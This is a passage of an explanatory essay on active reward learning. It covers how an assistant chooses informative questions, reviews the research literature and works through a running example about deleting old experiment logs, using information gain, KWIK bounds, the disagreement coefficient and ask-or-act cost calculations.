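With *δ* = 1, the value used in the simulations, a person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. In four simulated tasks, each with 100 simulated people, this option reduced wrong answers. Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, whether or not people could answer "about equal".

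Bıyık and colleagues then tested the two scores on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, each participant compared 30 pairs of movements, 15 chosen using each score, in random order and without knowing which score was used for which pair. They rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. In all three tasks, they found the information-gain questions easier (*p* < 0.005). With volume removal, participants more often said they could not tell the two options apart, a difference that was significant for the car and the tossing robot.

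At the end of those two tasks, participants also saw one movement for each score, based on the reward learned with it, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain. This result matters more, because easy questions would be no use if the robot learned less from them. But the study was small, and the participants had first ranked the features of each task to help them answer consistently. People who hadn't thought about their preferences in advance would probably give noisier answers.

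Answering a question also takes the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain, and their robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for even the best question.

### Labels, comparisons and choices between rewards

The questions about log files so far have all asked for a label, a verdict on a single case. Labels are awkward when the answer is a matter of degree or the case is a whole sequence of actions. Sadigh and colleagues point out that people find it hard to say how much reward an action deserves, and hard to demonstrate what they want when the task is aggressive driving or moving a robot arm with many joints. It is easier to watch two attempts and pick the better one.

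A comparison can also be less informative than a plain question. Suppose the assistant shows the researcher the files it would delete under readings A and C, and asks which result she prefers. If she meant A or D, she will choose A's result, and if she meant C, she will choose C's. If she meant B, each result treats one file wrongly and she has to guess. Even if she makes no other mistakes, the comparison yields 0.70 bits, less than a plain question about f3. If the assistant showed her the results of all four readings and she picked the best without error, her choice would provide 2 bits, enough to identify the reading she meant, but she would have to check all four lists carefully.

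Mindermann and colleagues ask people to choose between reward functions. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for an assistant that books flights. The assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight from her test list, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and it later books one. Inverse reward design would learn from her reward function only that the $7 flight was the best on the list. Their method, Active Inverse Reward Design, instead asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. With the first, the assistant would book a $6 overnight flight, and with the second, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but by choosing the second she reveals that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

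They tested two versions of this. In one, Alice picks from a short list of reward functions. In the other, called a feature query, she sets the weights of one or a few features while the system holds the rest fixed. She could do this with sliders and watch the behaviour change.

The tests used a list of 100 flights with 20 features each, and a grid where a robot had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. After each of 20 questions, Mindermann and colleagues measured *regret* in new environments, which is the reward lost by following the learned goal instead of the true one. Even randomly chosen short lists led to less regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the lists by information gain helped further. A method that built each list one reward at a time needed little computation and did as well as a search through 10,000 random lists.

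In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features as well as individual features. A learner that considered only individual features became confident but still performed badly in new environments. Information gain can therefore fall to nearly zero even when every goal the learner considers is wrong.

A program, not a person, answered the questions in these experiments, using the same answer model and error rate that the learner assumed. The results show how much information the questions could provide, but not whether people can answer them. Mindermann and colleagues list user studies as future work, but argue that choosing between rewards should be manageable because people can look at the behaviour each one produces.

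Their method also can't learn about a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as the lava in Alice's robot example. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method by collecting environments that the system encounters in use and asking the same question separately about each. Until the answers come in, the system favours actions whose reward it is most certain about. Liampas reports that this version adapted quickly to new features.

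### Inventing cases to ask about

Sometimes the most useful case to ask about is hypothetical. If no report currently cites any of the logs, readings A and D agree on every existing file, so the assistant can find out whether citations matter only by asking about an imaginary log that a report cites.

Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, creates such cases automatically. They illustrate it with a runaway train. One rule for the driver is to minimise the number of people harmed, and another is never to harm someone by switching tracks. The two rules agree if one track is empty or if the current track has fewer people on it than the other. They disagree if both tracks have people on them but the current track has more. This situation may never occur in training, so the system has to generate it.

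ReQueST first explores its environment at random and learns a model of what situations occur and how actions change them. It uses this model to invent a sequence of events *τ* that maximises

*J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*)

Here *J* is the score, *p*(*τ*) is how plausible the sequence is according to the model, and *λ* sets how much plausibility counts. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of reward models trains on the labels. The process then repeats.

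One score measures disagreement in the ensemble as the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between each member's prediction and the mean prediction. For a single step, this equals the information gain about which member is right, if all members are equally likely.

Reddy and colleagues add three other kinds of question. The first shows behaviour that the reward model rates very highly, to catch cases where it is wrong, which can include mistakes shared by the whole ensemble. The second shows behaviour that it rates very badly, and the third shows behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled.

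They tested ReQueST with simulated users on three tasks:

- **Handwritten digits.** The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test contained only 0 to 4.
- **Navigation.** An agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. In training it started far from the trap, but in the test it had to go around it.
- **Car racing.** An agent drove a car in a video game, with the same starting conditions in training and testing.

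In all three, ReQueST did better than methods that asked only about behaviour produced in the training environment. The clearest result was in navigation, where ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods learned to recognise none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

But Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task to check that inventing cases could help, and ReQueST could ask about any point on the map, including the trap. For the digits task, they trained its image model on all ten digits, so it could produce unlabelled pictures of the digits used in the test. When the test conditions matched the training conditions in these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. The random exploration at the start could also be dangerous in a real environment, although the system can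 reuse the resulting model for later tasks.

The value of each kind of question also varied by task. Leaving out the disagreement questions hurt performance on the digits and in navigation. In car racing, leaving out questions about badly rated behaviour hurt most, because cars rarely left the road unless ReQueST searched for such cases.

Realism was another trade-off. In navigation the method needed to ignore plausibility, but in car racing it worked best when every sequence had to be possible according to the learned model. Without that restriction, a person may find the invented driving hard to interpret, which is the same problem as with f6.

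### Telling the person what the question is about

If the assistant asks a question in words, such as "Should I keep logs that a report cites?", the answer applies to every cited log, not just f3. The researcher also knows why the assistant is asking. If it only shows her f3, she may think about the file's age and never notice the citation.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, ask people to compare robot movements and give them a short explanation of what the robot doesn't know. They observe that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing it how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. The robot could then wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter.

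The method sorts the task's features into those the person conveyed well, those she conveyed poorly, and those irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. It uses a technique from earlier work to detect the first two groups from the demonstrations. A language model identifies the irrelevant features by judging each feature ten times, and the majority judgment decides.

The robot then keeps its weight estimates for the features that the person conveyed well. For those she conveyed poorly, it discards what it inferred from the demonstrations and treats all weights as equally plausible. It assumes that the irrelevant features have weights close to zero. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the poorly conveyed features, so the questions it chooses by information gain compare movements that differ in those features.

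The explanation names the feature, such as distance to the laptop, and adds: "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." Merker and colleagues change the answer model to match:

*P*(*x*₁ | *w*) = exp( Σₗ *β*ₗ *w*ₗ *φ*ₗ(*x*₁) ) / [ exp( Σₗ *β*ₗ *w*ₗ *φ*ₗ(*x*₁) ) + exp( Σₗ *β*ₗ *w*ₗ *φ*ₗ(*x*₂) ) ]

Here *φ*ₗ(*x*) measures feature *l* in movement *x*, *w*ₗ is the feature's weight in the goal, and *β*ₗ is the attention the person pays to it. Without an explanation, every *β*ₗ has the same value. With one, *β*ₗ is zero for all features outside the poorly conveyed group, so the robot assumes the person ignores those features.

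Merker and colleagues first ran simulations in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop. Each scene had eight features, four of them relevant. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest.

The adjusted beliefs beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Standard active learning did worse because it started from what the flawed demonstrations implied and had to use its early questions to correct that.

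In the simulations, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers showed how the teacher felt about that feature, but not how to balance it against the others.

In the user study, 12 participants answered questions about the coffee task under four conditions: with or without the adjusted beliefs, and with or without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten questions when the robot had learned too little about the laptop and ten when it had learned too little about the person. Both the adjusted beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and using both helped most.

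Participants also found the questions easier to understand and answer with an explanation. Their average workload score was 17.2 out of 100 with both changes, compared with 24.7 with neither. But their rankings of the four conditions didn't differ significantly, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. One wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others, a weakness that also appeared in the simulations.

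These results come from favourable conditions. Merker and colleagues generated the flawed demonstrations by computer and gave the robot the correct grouping of features. They also told participants which four objectives mattered and judged success against a reward they had set themselves. The study shows that people can pass on a known goal more efficiently this way, but not that the robot can work out what a real teacher has neglected. In the simulations, the robot had to group the features itself. When it put a feature that the demonstrations had conveyed well in the wrong group, it discarded good information and started off worse.

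An explanation can also correct a false impression left by a question. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't, and the owner will think the robot is still confused about stacking. In the paper's studies, people learned no more about the robot's progress from the most informative questions than from random ones. When the robot balanced gaining information against showing what it already knew, it learned just as quickly and people understood better what it had learned.

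### Objections

Soares worries that a system that takes care to ask questions may still ask the wrong ones. He imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation differences. It gets to whether happy-looking human shapes need to have brains long after the programmers have lost interest.

Choosing questions by information gain doesn't prevent this. Suppose the system thinks there is a 50% chance that wind matters to people and a 20% chance that brains do. If people answer without error, asking about wind yields 1 bit and asking about brains yields 0.72, so the system asks about wind first. Scoring questions by how much they improve the decision would help if the answer about brains changed what the system did and the answer about wind didn't. But the system would already need a rough idea of how much is at stake in each case.

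Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or having the system use a model of its operators. Merker and colleagues do something like the latter by asking a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. In their simulations, this filter alone improved on standard active learning, though by less than the full method did. So the objection is now somewhat weaker for everyday tasks, where a language model can easily identify the apple as irrelevant.

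A filter can also remove something important. Merker and colleagues instruct the language model to mark a feature as irrelevant if it is unclear whether it would affect behaviour. When the robot gives explanations, it assumes that people ignore the features it has filtered out, so their answers can't correct a filtering mistake. The features most at risk are those that matter only in unusual circumstances, which are also the ones a person is most likely to leave out of her instructions.

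Arbital distinguishes finding the edge of one concept from noticing a second concept. One could reply that a scoring rule can handle both, as long as the list includes both kinds of interpretation. If readings A and B are both listed, a question about a .csv file has a positive score.

The assistant may still ask about the .csv file late. Suppose it is 90% sure that the researcher means files in the logs folder rather than files ending in .log, and considers 16 age cut-offs equally likely. Four well-chosen questions about age would yield 1 bit each, while the question about the .csv file would yield only 0.47, so the assistant will ask all four age questions first. Yet the exact cut-off affects only files of about that age, whereas the .csv question affects every old .csv file in the folder.

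If the other concept isn't on the list, no score will help, and the system needs a way to find it. Arbital suggests blocking the concept the system has already learned and checking whether it can learn a different one from the same examples. DivDis does something similar.

Arbital also suggests generating random examples of the learned concept and testing whether a program can tell them from the real ones. For a network that had learned brightness, the examples would be bright patches of pixels, which look nothing like photographs of tanks. The difference would show that the photographs share something that the network's concept leaves out. But the photographs share many features, including trees, sky and the style of the camera. A system that treated every such feature as a possible part of the goal would notice the tanks, but it would also have to ask many more questions like the one about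 wind patterns.

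## How many questions are needed

Two well-chosen questions are always enough to identify which of the four readings of "delete the old experiment logs" the researcher meant. If she answers "keep" for f5, a question about f4 identifies the reading, as before. If she answers "delete", A and D remain, and a question about f3 separates them.

An assistant that asks about the files in the order it reaches them may need more questions. Suppose it reaches f3 first and she answers "delete", which rules out only D. It then reaches f4, and another "delete" rules out only C. It still has to ask about f5 to separate A from B. It never needs more than three questions, because each question about a disputed file rules out at least one reading.

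### From four readings to a thousand

Both counts generalise. Suppose there are *N* readings, every two of which differ on some case, and a person answers yes-or-no questions without mistakes. After *k* questions she can have given at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. If that is less than *N*, at least two readings fit the same sequence and the assistant can't tell them apart. So in the worst case

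log₂ *N* ≤ number of questions ≤ *N* − 1

For 1,000 readings, the limits are 10 and 999.

The order of the questions is only part of the difference. Suppose the 1,000 readings are age cut-offs from 1 to 1,000 days. Asking about a 500-day-old file splits them in half, the next question splits the remainder in half, and ten questions are enough. Now suppose the researcher wants to keep exactly one of 1,000 files and the assistant doesn't know which. Each "delete" rules out only one reading, so even the best order may take 999 questions. The scoring rules for choosing questions can't help here, because asking about any one file is as uninformative as asking about any other. Questions in words, such as "Is it one of the first 500 on the list?", can bring the number back to ten if she can answer them.

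### Asking whenever the readings disagree

An assistant often can't choose the order, because files turn up as people create them. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study learners in this position. Their framework, KWIK for short, is the one that Taylor and colleagues discussed as the nearest existing approach to inductive ambiguity identification. A run goes as follows:

1. The learner receives a set of hypotheses *H* and two tolerances, *ε* for the size of an error and *δ* for the chance of failure. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from *H*.
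2. The adversary presents a case.
3. The learner either gives an answer within *ε* of the true one or says "I don't know".
4. If it says "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, possibly with some noise. The adversary then presents another case.

A run fails if even one answer falls outside the tolerance, and the probability of failure can't exceed *δ*. The learner can output "I don't know" at most a fixed number of times, however long the run lasts. The adversary stands for the worst possible order of cases, so these guarantees don't require future cases to resemble past ones.

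For a finite *H* and answers without noise, Li and colleagues give an *enumeration algorithm* that works much like the log assistant. If the remaining hypotheses agree on a case, the algorithm outputs their verdict, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. If they differ, it outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct verdict, which rules out at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis is never ruled out, so after at most |*H*| − 1 questions it is the only one left.

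A learner could ask about every distinct case once and remember the answers, but a good list of hypotheses can greatly reduce the number of questions. In Li and colleagues' example, one of a bar's regular customers starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups to ask about, but only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 89 questions to predict whether any given group will have a fight.

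Many goals are weighted sums of features, like the reward Alice wrote for her robot. There are infinitely many possible weights, so counting hypotheses doesn't help, but a learner can still work out what it knows. Li and colleagues describe an agent that travels along roads whose cost is an unknown weighted sum of three features. It learns from its usual route that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can subtract to find that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, though it has never used one, but it can't work out the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1).

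An agent that guessed the weights would do worse. A weight of 1 for every feature fits all the roads it has used, but implies that an alternative route costs 14 when it really costs 12. The agent would therefore stay on its usual route, which costs 13, forever. The KWIK learner detects that it can't yet predict the cost of (0, 0, 1) and finds out. Each discovery adds a combination of features that the earlier ones didn't cover, and with *d* features this can happen at most *d* times.

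Alice's reward had four weights, so four answers would be enough to determine them. But she would have to say exactly how much each route was worth, which people usually can't do.

### When the answers are noisy

With noisy answers, the limit for weighted sums rises from *d* to roughly *d*³/*ε*⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of features multiplies this limit by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16.

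The simplest noisy problem shows where such large numbers come from. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability, and the learner has to estimate it to within *ε*, with a chance of at most *δ* of being further out. Li and colleagues show that it is enough to see *T* tosses, where

*T* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Suppose the assistant serves a large laboratory and wants to know what share of its members would delete a cited log. It will accept an error of up to 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of a larger one, so *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05. Then *T* must be at least ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4, so the assistant has to ask 185 members chosen at random. For an error of up to one percentage point, it would have to ask 18,445.

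Choosing between interpretations takes far fewer questions when their predictions are very different. A single label for the photograph of the wild cat, for instance, moved the odds to 19 to 1. Noise adds many questions when the system has to measure a quantity precisely, or when the rival interpretations predict nearly the same answers.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Forbidding mistakes can greatly increase the number of questions a learner needs, even without noise. Suppose each file has *n* yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in the logs folder and whether its experiment has finished. The researcher wants to delete a file only if its features meet every condition in a list, a rule called a conjunction. Li and colleagues point out that the number of questions can grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *n*/2 for a learner that must never be wrong, while a learner that may guess makes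 at most *n* + 1 mistakes. For 40 features, that is on the order of a million questions, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

For example, suppose her rule specifies a value for each of ten yes-or-no features. Then only one of the 1,024 possible combinations should be discarded. Each "keep" answer rules out only the combination she was asked about, so an assistant that isn't allowed to make mistakes has to keep asking until it finds the one to discard.

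An assistant that is allowed to guess can keep every file until the user tells it that it should have deleted one. It then deletes only files that match that one on all ten features. Each time it wrongly keeps another file, the two files must differ on at least one feature in its rule. That feature is irrelevant, so the assistant removes it from the rule. This can happen at most ten times, so the assistant makes at most 11 mistakes, counting the first. It never deletes a file the user wanted to keep, because its rule always includes every condition in the user's rule. Wrongly keeping a few files does little harm, so avoiding these mistakes wouldn't justify asking a thousand questions.

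Sometimes a wrong guess is harmful but not disastrous. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study how many fewer questions a learner needs if it may make *k* mistakes. For *k* = 1 and 1,000 readings, their basic method uses a threshold of about 32, the square root of 1,000. If fewer readings than that give the minority answer, the learner uses the majority answer; otherwise, it asks.

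Each question then rules out at least 32 readings, so the learner asks at most 31 questions before its first mistake. If it makes a mistake, the minority was right, so fewer than 32 readings remain, and the enumeration algorithm handles those. The total is about 60 questions instead of 999, and a version that keeps adjusting the threshold needs about 45. In general, the basic method needs at most (*k* + 1)*N*^(1/(*k*+1)) questions, which is 30 for two permitted mistakes and 22 for three. With ten permitted mistakes, the learner needs no questions, because it can always follow the majority and each mistake at least halves the list.

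These methods have to go through the whole list for every case, which is impractical if the list is long. Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast method for rules in which any one of several features is enough to decide the matter. Suppose there are ten possible reasons to keep a file, such as a citation or a running experiment, and the assistant doesn't know which of them the researcher cares about. It acts as follows:

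- If the file has a reason that she is known to care about, the assistant keeps it.
- If all the file's reasons are known not to matter to her, the assistant deletes it.
- If exactly one reason is still in doubt, it asks.
- If two or more are in doubt, it keeps the file without asking.

If she did want the file deleted, none of the doubtful reasons mattered, and one mistake has settled at least two of them. The assistant's questions and mistakes never total more than ten. At most five are mistakes, and every mistake is keeping a file too long.

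In Sayedi and colleagues' model, though, the learner finds out the correct answer after every case, whether or not it asked. A researcher who never looks in the logs folder gives no such feedback. If the assistant wrongly deletes a file, she may not notice until she needs it.

### How quickly the disputed cases run out

We can get a more useful count if we care about the overall error rate rather than the worst possible order of files. Suppose an assistant sees a random stream of files and asks only about the disputed ones. It asks fewer questions over time if disputed files become rare as the candidate set shrinks. The *disagreement coefficient*, introduced by the learning theorist Steve Hanneke in 2007, measures this.

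Let *h*₀ be the true rule, and take all the rules in *H* that differ from it on at most a share *r* of the files. Some files are in dispute among these rules. Divide the share of disputed files by *r*. The coefficient *θ* is the largest value that this ratio takes as *r* varies:

*θ* = maxᵣ [ share of cases in dispute among rules within *r* of *h*₀ ] / *r*

Suppose the files' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100 days and the true rule is to delete files more than 30 days old. The cut-offs that differ from the true rule on at most 1% of files (*r* = 1%) lie between 29 and 31 days. They differ from each other only on files in that age range, 2% of the total. For *r* = 10%, the disputed share is 20%. The disputed share is never more than twice *r*, so *θ* = 2.

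Now suppose there are 1,000 files and the true rule is to delete them all, but for each file there is also a candidate rule that deletes everything except that file. Each of these other rules differs from the true one on only 0.1% of the files, but every file is in dispute because one of the rules would keep it. The ratio is 100% divided by 0.1%, so *θ* = 1,000.

For error-free answers and rules of a given complexity, the number of questions needed to reach an error rate of *ε* grows roughly as *θ* log(1/*ε*). If every file is labelled instead, the number of labels needed grows as 1/*ε*. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% then takes ten times as many labels, while a learner with a small *θ* that asks only about disputed files needs about one and a half times as many. The saving disappears when *θ* = 1,000, as can happen when a rule has rare exceptions. Even an error rate of 0.1% is too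 high if the one misjudged file in a thousand is the log that a report depends on.

### When a mistake can't be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider irreparable mistakes. At each of *T* steps, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities, but their product is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as *T* grows.

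They assume what they call *local generalisation*. This means that if the agent does what the mentor would do in a similar situation, instead of what she would do in the present one, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

They prove that, even with this assumption, an agent whose share of questions approaches zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, either of two actions may be right, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to infer the right action in another.

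With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, at least nine in ten sections never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. A wrong action causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 times on average, but the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe on all of those steps is about 1 in 77,000.

The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of limited complexity. Plaut and colleagues use two measures of complexity from learning theory. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, and their result holds if this number is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the family's policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. If only the VC dimension is finite, their result also requires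 that no small region of situations has too much of the probability.

Their agent mostly follows a standard learning method, which gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's past answers. To update these weights, the agent occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks when its situation is far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the damage from each one. Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

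The share of questions falls very slowly as the run gets longer. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the share falls roughly as *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the length of the run. To halve the share, the run must be 64 times as long when *n* is 1 and about four trillion times as long when *n* is 10.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where the agent's actions determine what situations it meets next. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't learn by trying, because its first choice is final, but a mentor can show it which action to choose.

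Regret here is the total reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point, minus what the agent collects. An agent that took the wrong action at the start therefore keeps accumulating regret, even if it then does as well as it can. Under similar assumptions, the average regret per step and the share of questions again approach zero. The share of questions falls faster than in the 2024 result, but when each situation is described by ten numbers, halving that share still takes a run about four million times as long.

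Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to know the family of policies, observe the situation completely and measure distances between situations perfectly. The distance measure is a serious problem for the log assistant. If the measure leaves out citations, the cited log f3 counts as identical to f1, so the assistant treats f3 as familiar and deletes it without asking. The 2024 paper also shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, however familiar the situation, no agent can both avoid catastrophe and stop asking, even with a family of finite VC dimension and well-spread situations.

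### Goals that the answers can't separate

All these counts assume that enough answers would reveal the goal, but some rival goals would produce the same answers no matter how many questions people answered.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that learns by watching a person do a series of tasks. The person's reward in each task combines a known part specific to that task, such as parking a car, with an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as consideration for other drivers. The agent can never identify the unknown part from a single task, because infinitely many rewards would lead to the same behaviour.

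An agent that can design the tasks needs few demonstrations. In each task, every state offers a choice between staying and moving to a reference state whose reward is zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, so the person's choice shows whether the state's hidden value is above or below a level set by that amount. The agent then adjusts the amount to halve the range of possible values for each state. If all values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each one to within 0.01.

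The number of demonstrations is the same for ten states or 10,000 only because each one shows what the person would do in every state. With 10,000 states, the seven demonstrations contain about 70,000 yes-or-no choices, so counting demonstrations greatly understates the person's work.

If someone else chooses the tasks, the agent acts on its best estimate and gets a demonstration only when it makes a mistake, meaning its behaviour falls short by more than *ε*. With *d* features, Amin and colleagues' algorithm makes at most 2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/*ε*) mistakes, or about 1,065 for ten features and *ε* = 0.1. They also prove that a hostile sequence of tasks can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* log(1/*ε*), so the limit here must depend on the number of features, unlike the limit when the agent designs its own tasks.

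An agent can make few mistakes without having learned the goal. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy one demonstration and learn nothing more about what the person would want in other situations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that a few well-chosen environments can remove from ambiguity that no environment can remove. Amin and Singh regard the permanent kind as superficial. For example, adding the same constant to the reward of every state never changes what the person should do.

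Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable after infinitely many answers of a given kind. One harmless type of ambiguity is called *potential shaping*. Suppose a robot gets five extra points for entering the kitchen and loses five when it leaves. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, every route that starts and ends outside the kitchen has the same score as before. In symbols, the new reward for moving from state *s* to *s*′ by action *a* is

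*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* *Φ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *Φ* is the bonus attached to each state and *γ* is the discount. The best behaviour is the same under both rewards in every environment, so there is no need to ask which one the person means.

Another type of disagreement is more dangerous. Suppose that going through a gate leads a robot to a garden half the time and to a road half the time. One reward gives 1 point for each. Another gives 3 for the garden and −1 for the road. Both average 1 point, so a person with either reward would use the gate equally often, and no number of demonstrations could distinguish the two. If the robot then moves to a place where the gate always leads to the road, going through it still earns 1 point under the first reward but loses 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of an action have changed,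 a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can assign any value to that action.

Asking the person to compare arriving in the garden with arriving on the road would separate the two rewards. Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour are the most informative answers that Skalse and colleagues consider, apart from exact scores. If people choose according to the noisy answer model used for comparisons, and the system asks about each pair an unlimited number of times, the answers determine every reward except those for impossible events.

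This works only because people make mistakes. Under that model, how often someone picks the better of two outcomes shows how much better it is. If she never made mistakes, her choices would show only which outcome was better, which isn't enough to tell whether she would prefer a middling outcome for certain or an even chance of the best or the worst. But the extra information depends on her mistakes following the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues accept that people's behaviour rarely fits such models.

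### Asking the same question again

Suppose the researcher answers one question in ten wrongly. An assistant that needs ten correct answers to pick out one of 1,000 readings will get all ten only 35% of the time. The obvious remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. This is wrong if two or three of the answers are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

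The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of getting all ten right rises to 75%. With five repetitions, the error rate is 0.9% and the chance is 92%, but this requires 50 questions.

Repeating every question is wasteful, since the assistant could repeat questions only in doubtful cases. But even with perfectly chosen questions, it would need about 19 on average to be nearly certain which of 1,000 readings is right, if answers have a 10% error rate. Each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and picking out one reading takes about 10 bits.

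The fall to 2.8% also requires the errors to be independent. Repetition helps if the researcher clicks the wrong button one time in ten, but if she thinks an experiment has finished when it hasn't, she will give the same wrong answer three times, and the error rate stays at 10%. If half of her errors are of this lasting kind, three repetitions reduce the error rate only to 5.8%, and no number of repetitions will take it below 5%. Asking other people helps only if they don't share her mistake.

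### Assumptions that real goals break

Most of these guarantees again hold only if the true goal is on the list. Li and colleagues require the limit on questions to hold even when it isn't, but the learner's answers may then be wrong. So an assistant that has stopped asking questions hasn't necessarily found the goal.

The counting bounds help somewhat with this, because a longer list can require only a few more questions. If the order to delete old logs has 20 possible exceptions, and each may or may not apply, it has over a million readings. Twenty questions are enough to find the right one if the assistant can ask about each exception separately. Li and colleagues also show how to combine several families of hypotheses when answers are free of noise. The combined learner asks a question if the learner for any family would ask it, or if the families' answers differ. It asks at most the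 sum of the separate limits, plus one question for each family after the first. So designers can include many goals they consider unlikely without adding many questions.

The guarantees also assume that the goal stays the same. The enumeration algorithm permanently discards a reading after one contrary answer, and Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor with a fixed policy. A researcher may be happy to delete cited logs in March and want to keep them in April, after a reviewer asks for the data. Both answers are honest, but the assistant dropped reading D in March and will not ask her about cited logs again.

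## Deciding whether to ask, act or hold back

When the readings of the researcher's instruction disagree about a file, the assistant can ask her, act on its best guess, or hold back and leave the file alone. Even one question takes some of her time, and not every question is worth it. Holding back can also be a mistake, since she did want the old logs deleted.

Readings A, B and C call for deleting f3, the log that a report cites, and D calls for keeping it. Suppose that all four readings are equally likely, that wrongly deleting f3 loses 20 points, twice as much as in the earlier example, and that wrongly keeping it still loses 1.

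| Option | Expected loss, before the cost of asking |
|---|---|
| Delete f3 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| Keep f3 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Ask, if her answers are always right | 0 |
| Ask, if one answer in ten is wrong | 0.575 |

The assistant should ask if an answer would reduce the expected loss by more than the loss from asking. Doubling the penalty for a wrong deletion makes no difference if the assistant would keep the file anyway, so a perfect answer still reduces the expected loss by 0.75.

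If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is worth much less. She says "delete" 70% of the time, and when she does, there is still a 3.6% chance that she means D. Deleting f3 then has an expected loss of 0.71, not much better than 0.96 for keeping it. If she says "keep", the assistant keeps the file, with an expected loss of 0.25. The average over both answers is 0.575, so asking is worth only 0.75 − 0.575 = 0.175.

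With a penalty above 27 points, one such answer is worth nothing, because the assistant would keep the file even if she said "delete". Unreliable answers can therefore lose value as the penalty rises. But the assistant could ask twice, and with a penalty of 30, two answers are worth 0.53 together if her mistakes are independent.

Suppose the penalty for asking is 1 point, the same as for wrongly keeping one file. Asking about f3 alone isn't worth the penalty, even if she never makes mistakes. But if 100 files are like f3, one answer about cited logs in general settles all of them. That answer is worth 75 points if she is always right and 17.5 if one answer in ten is wrong, so the assistant should ask.

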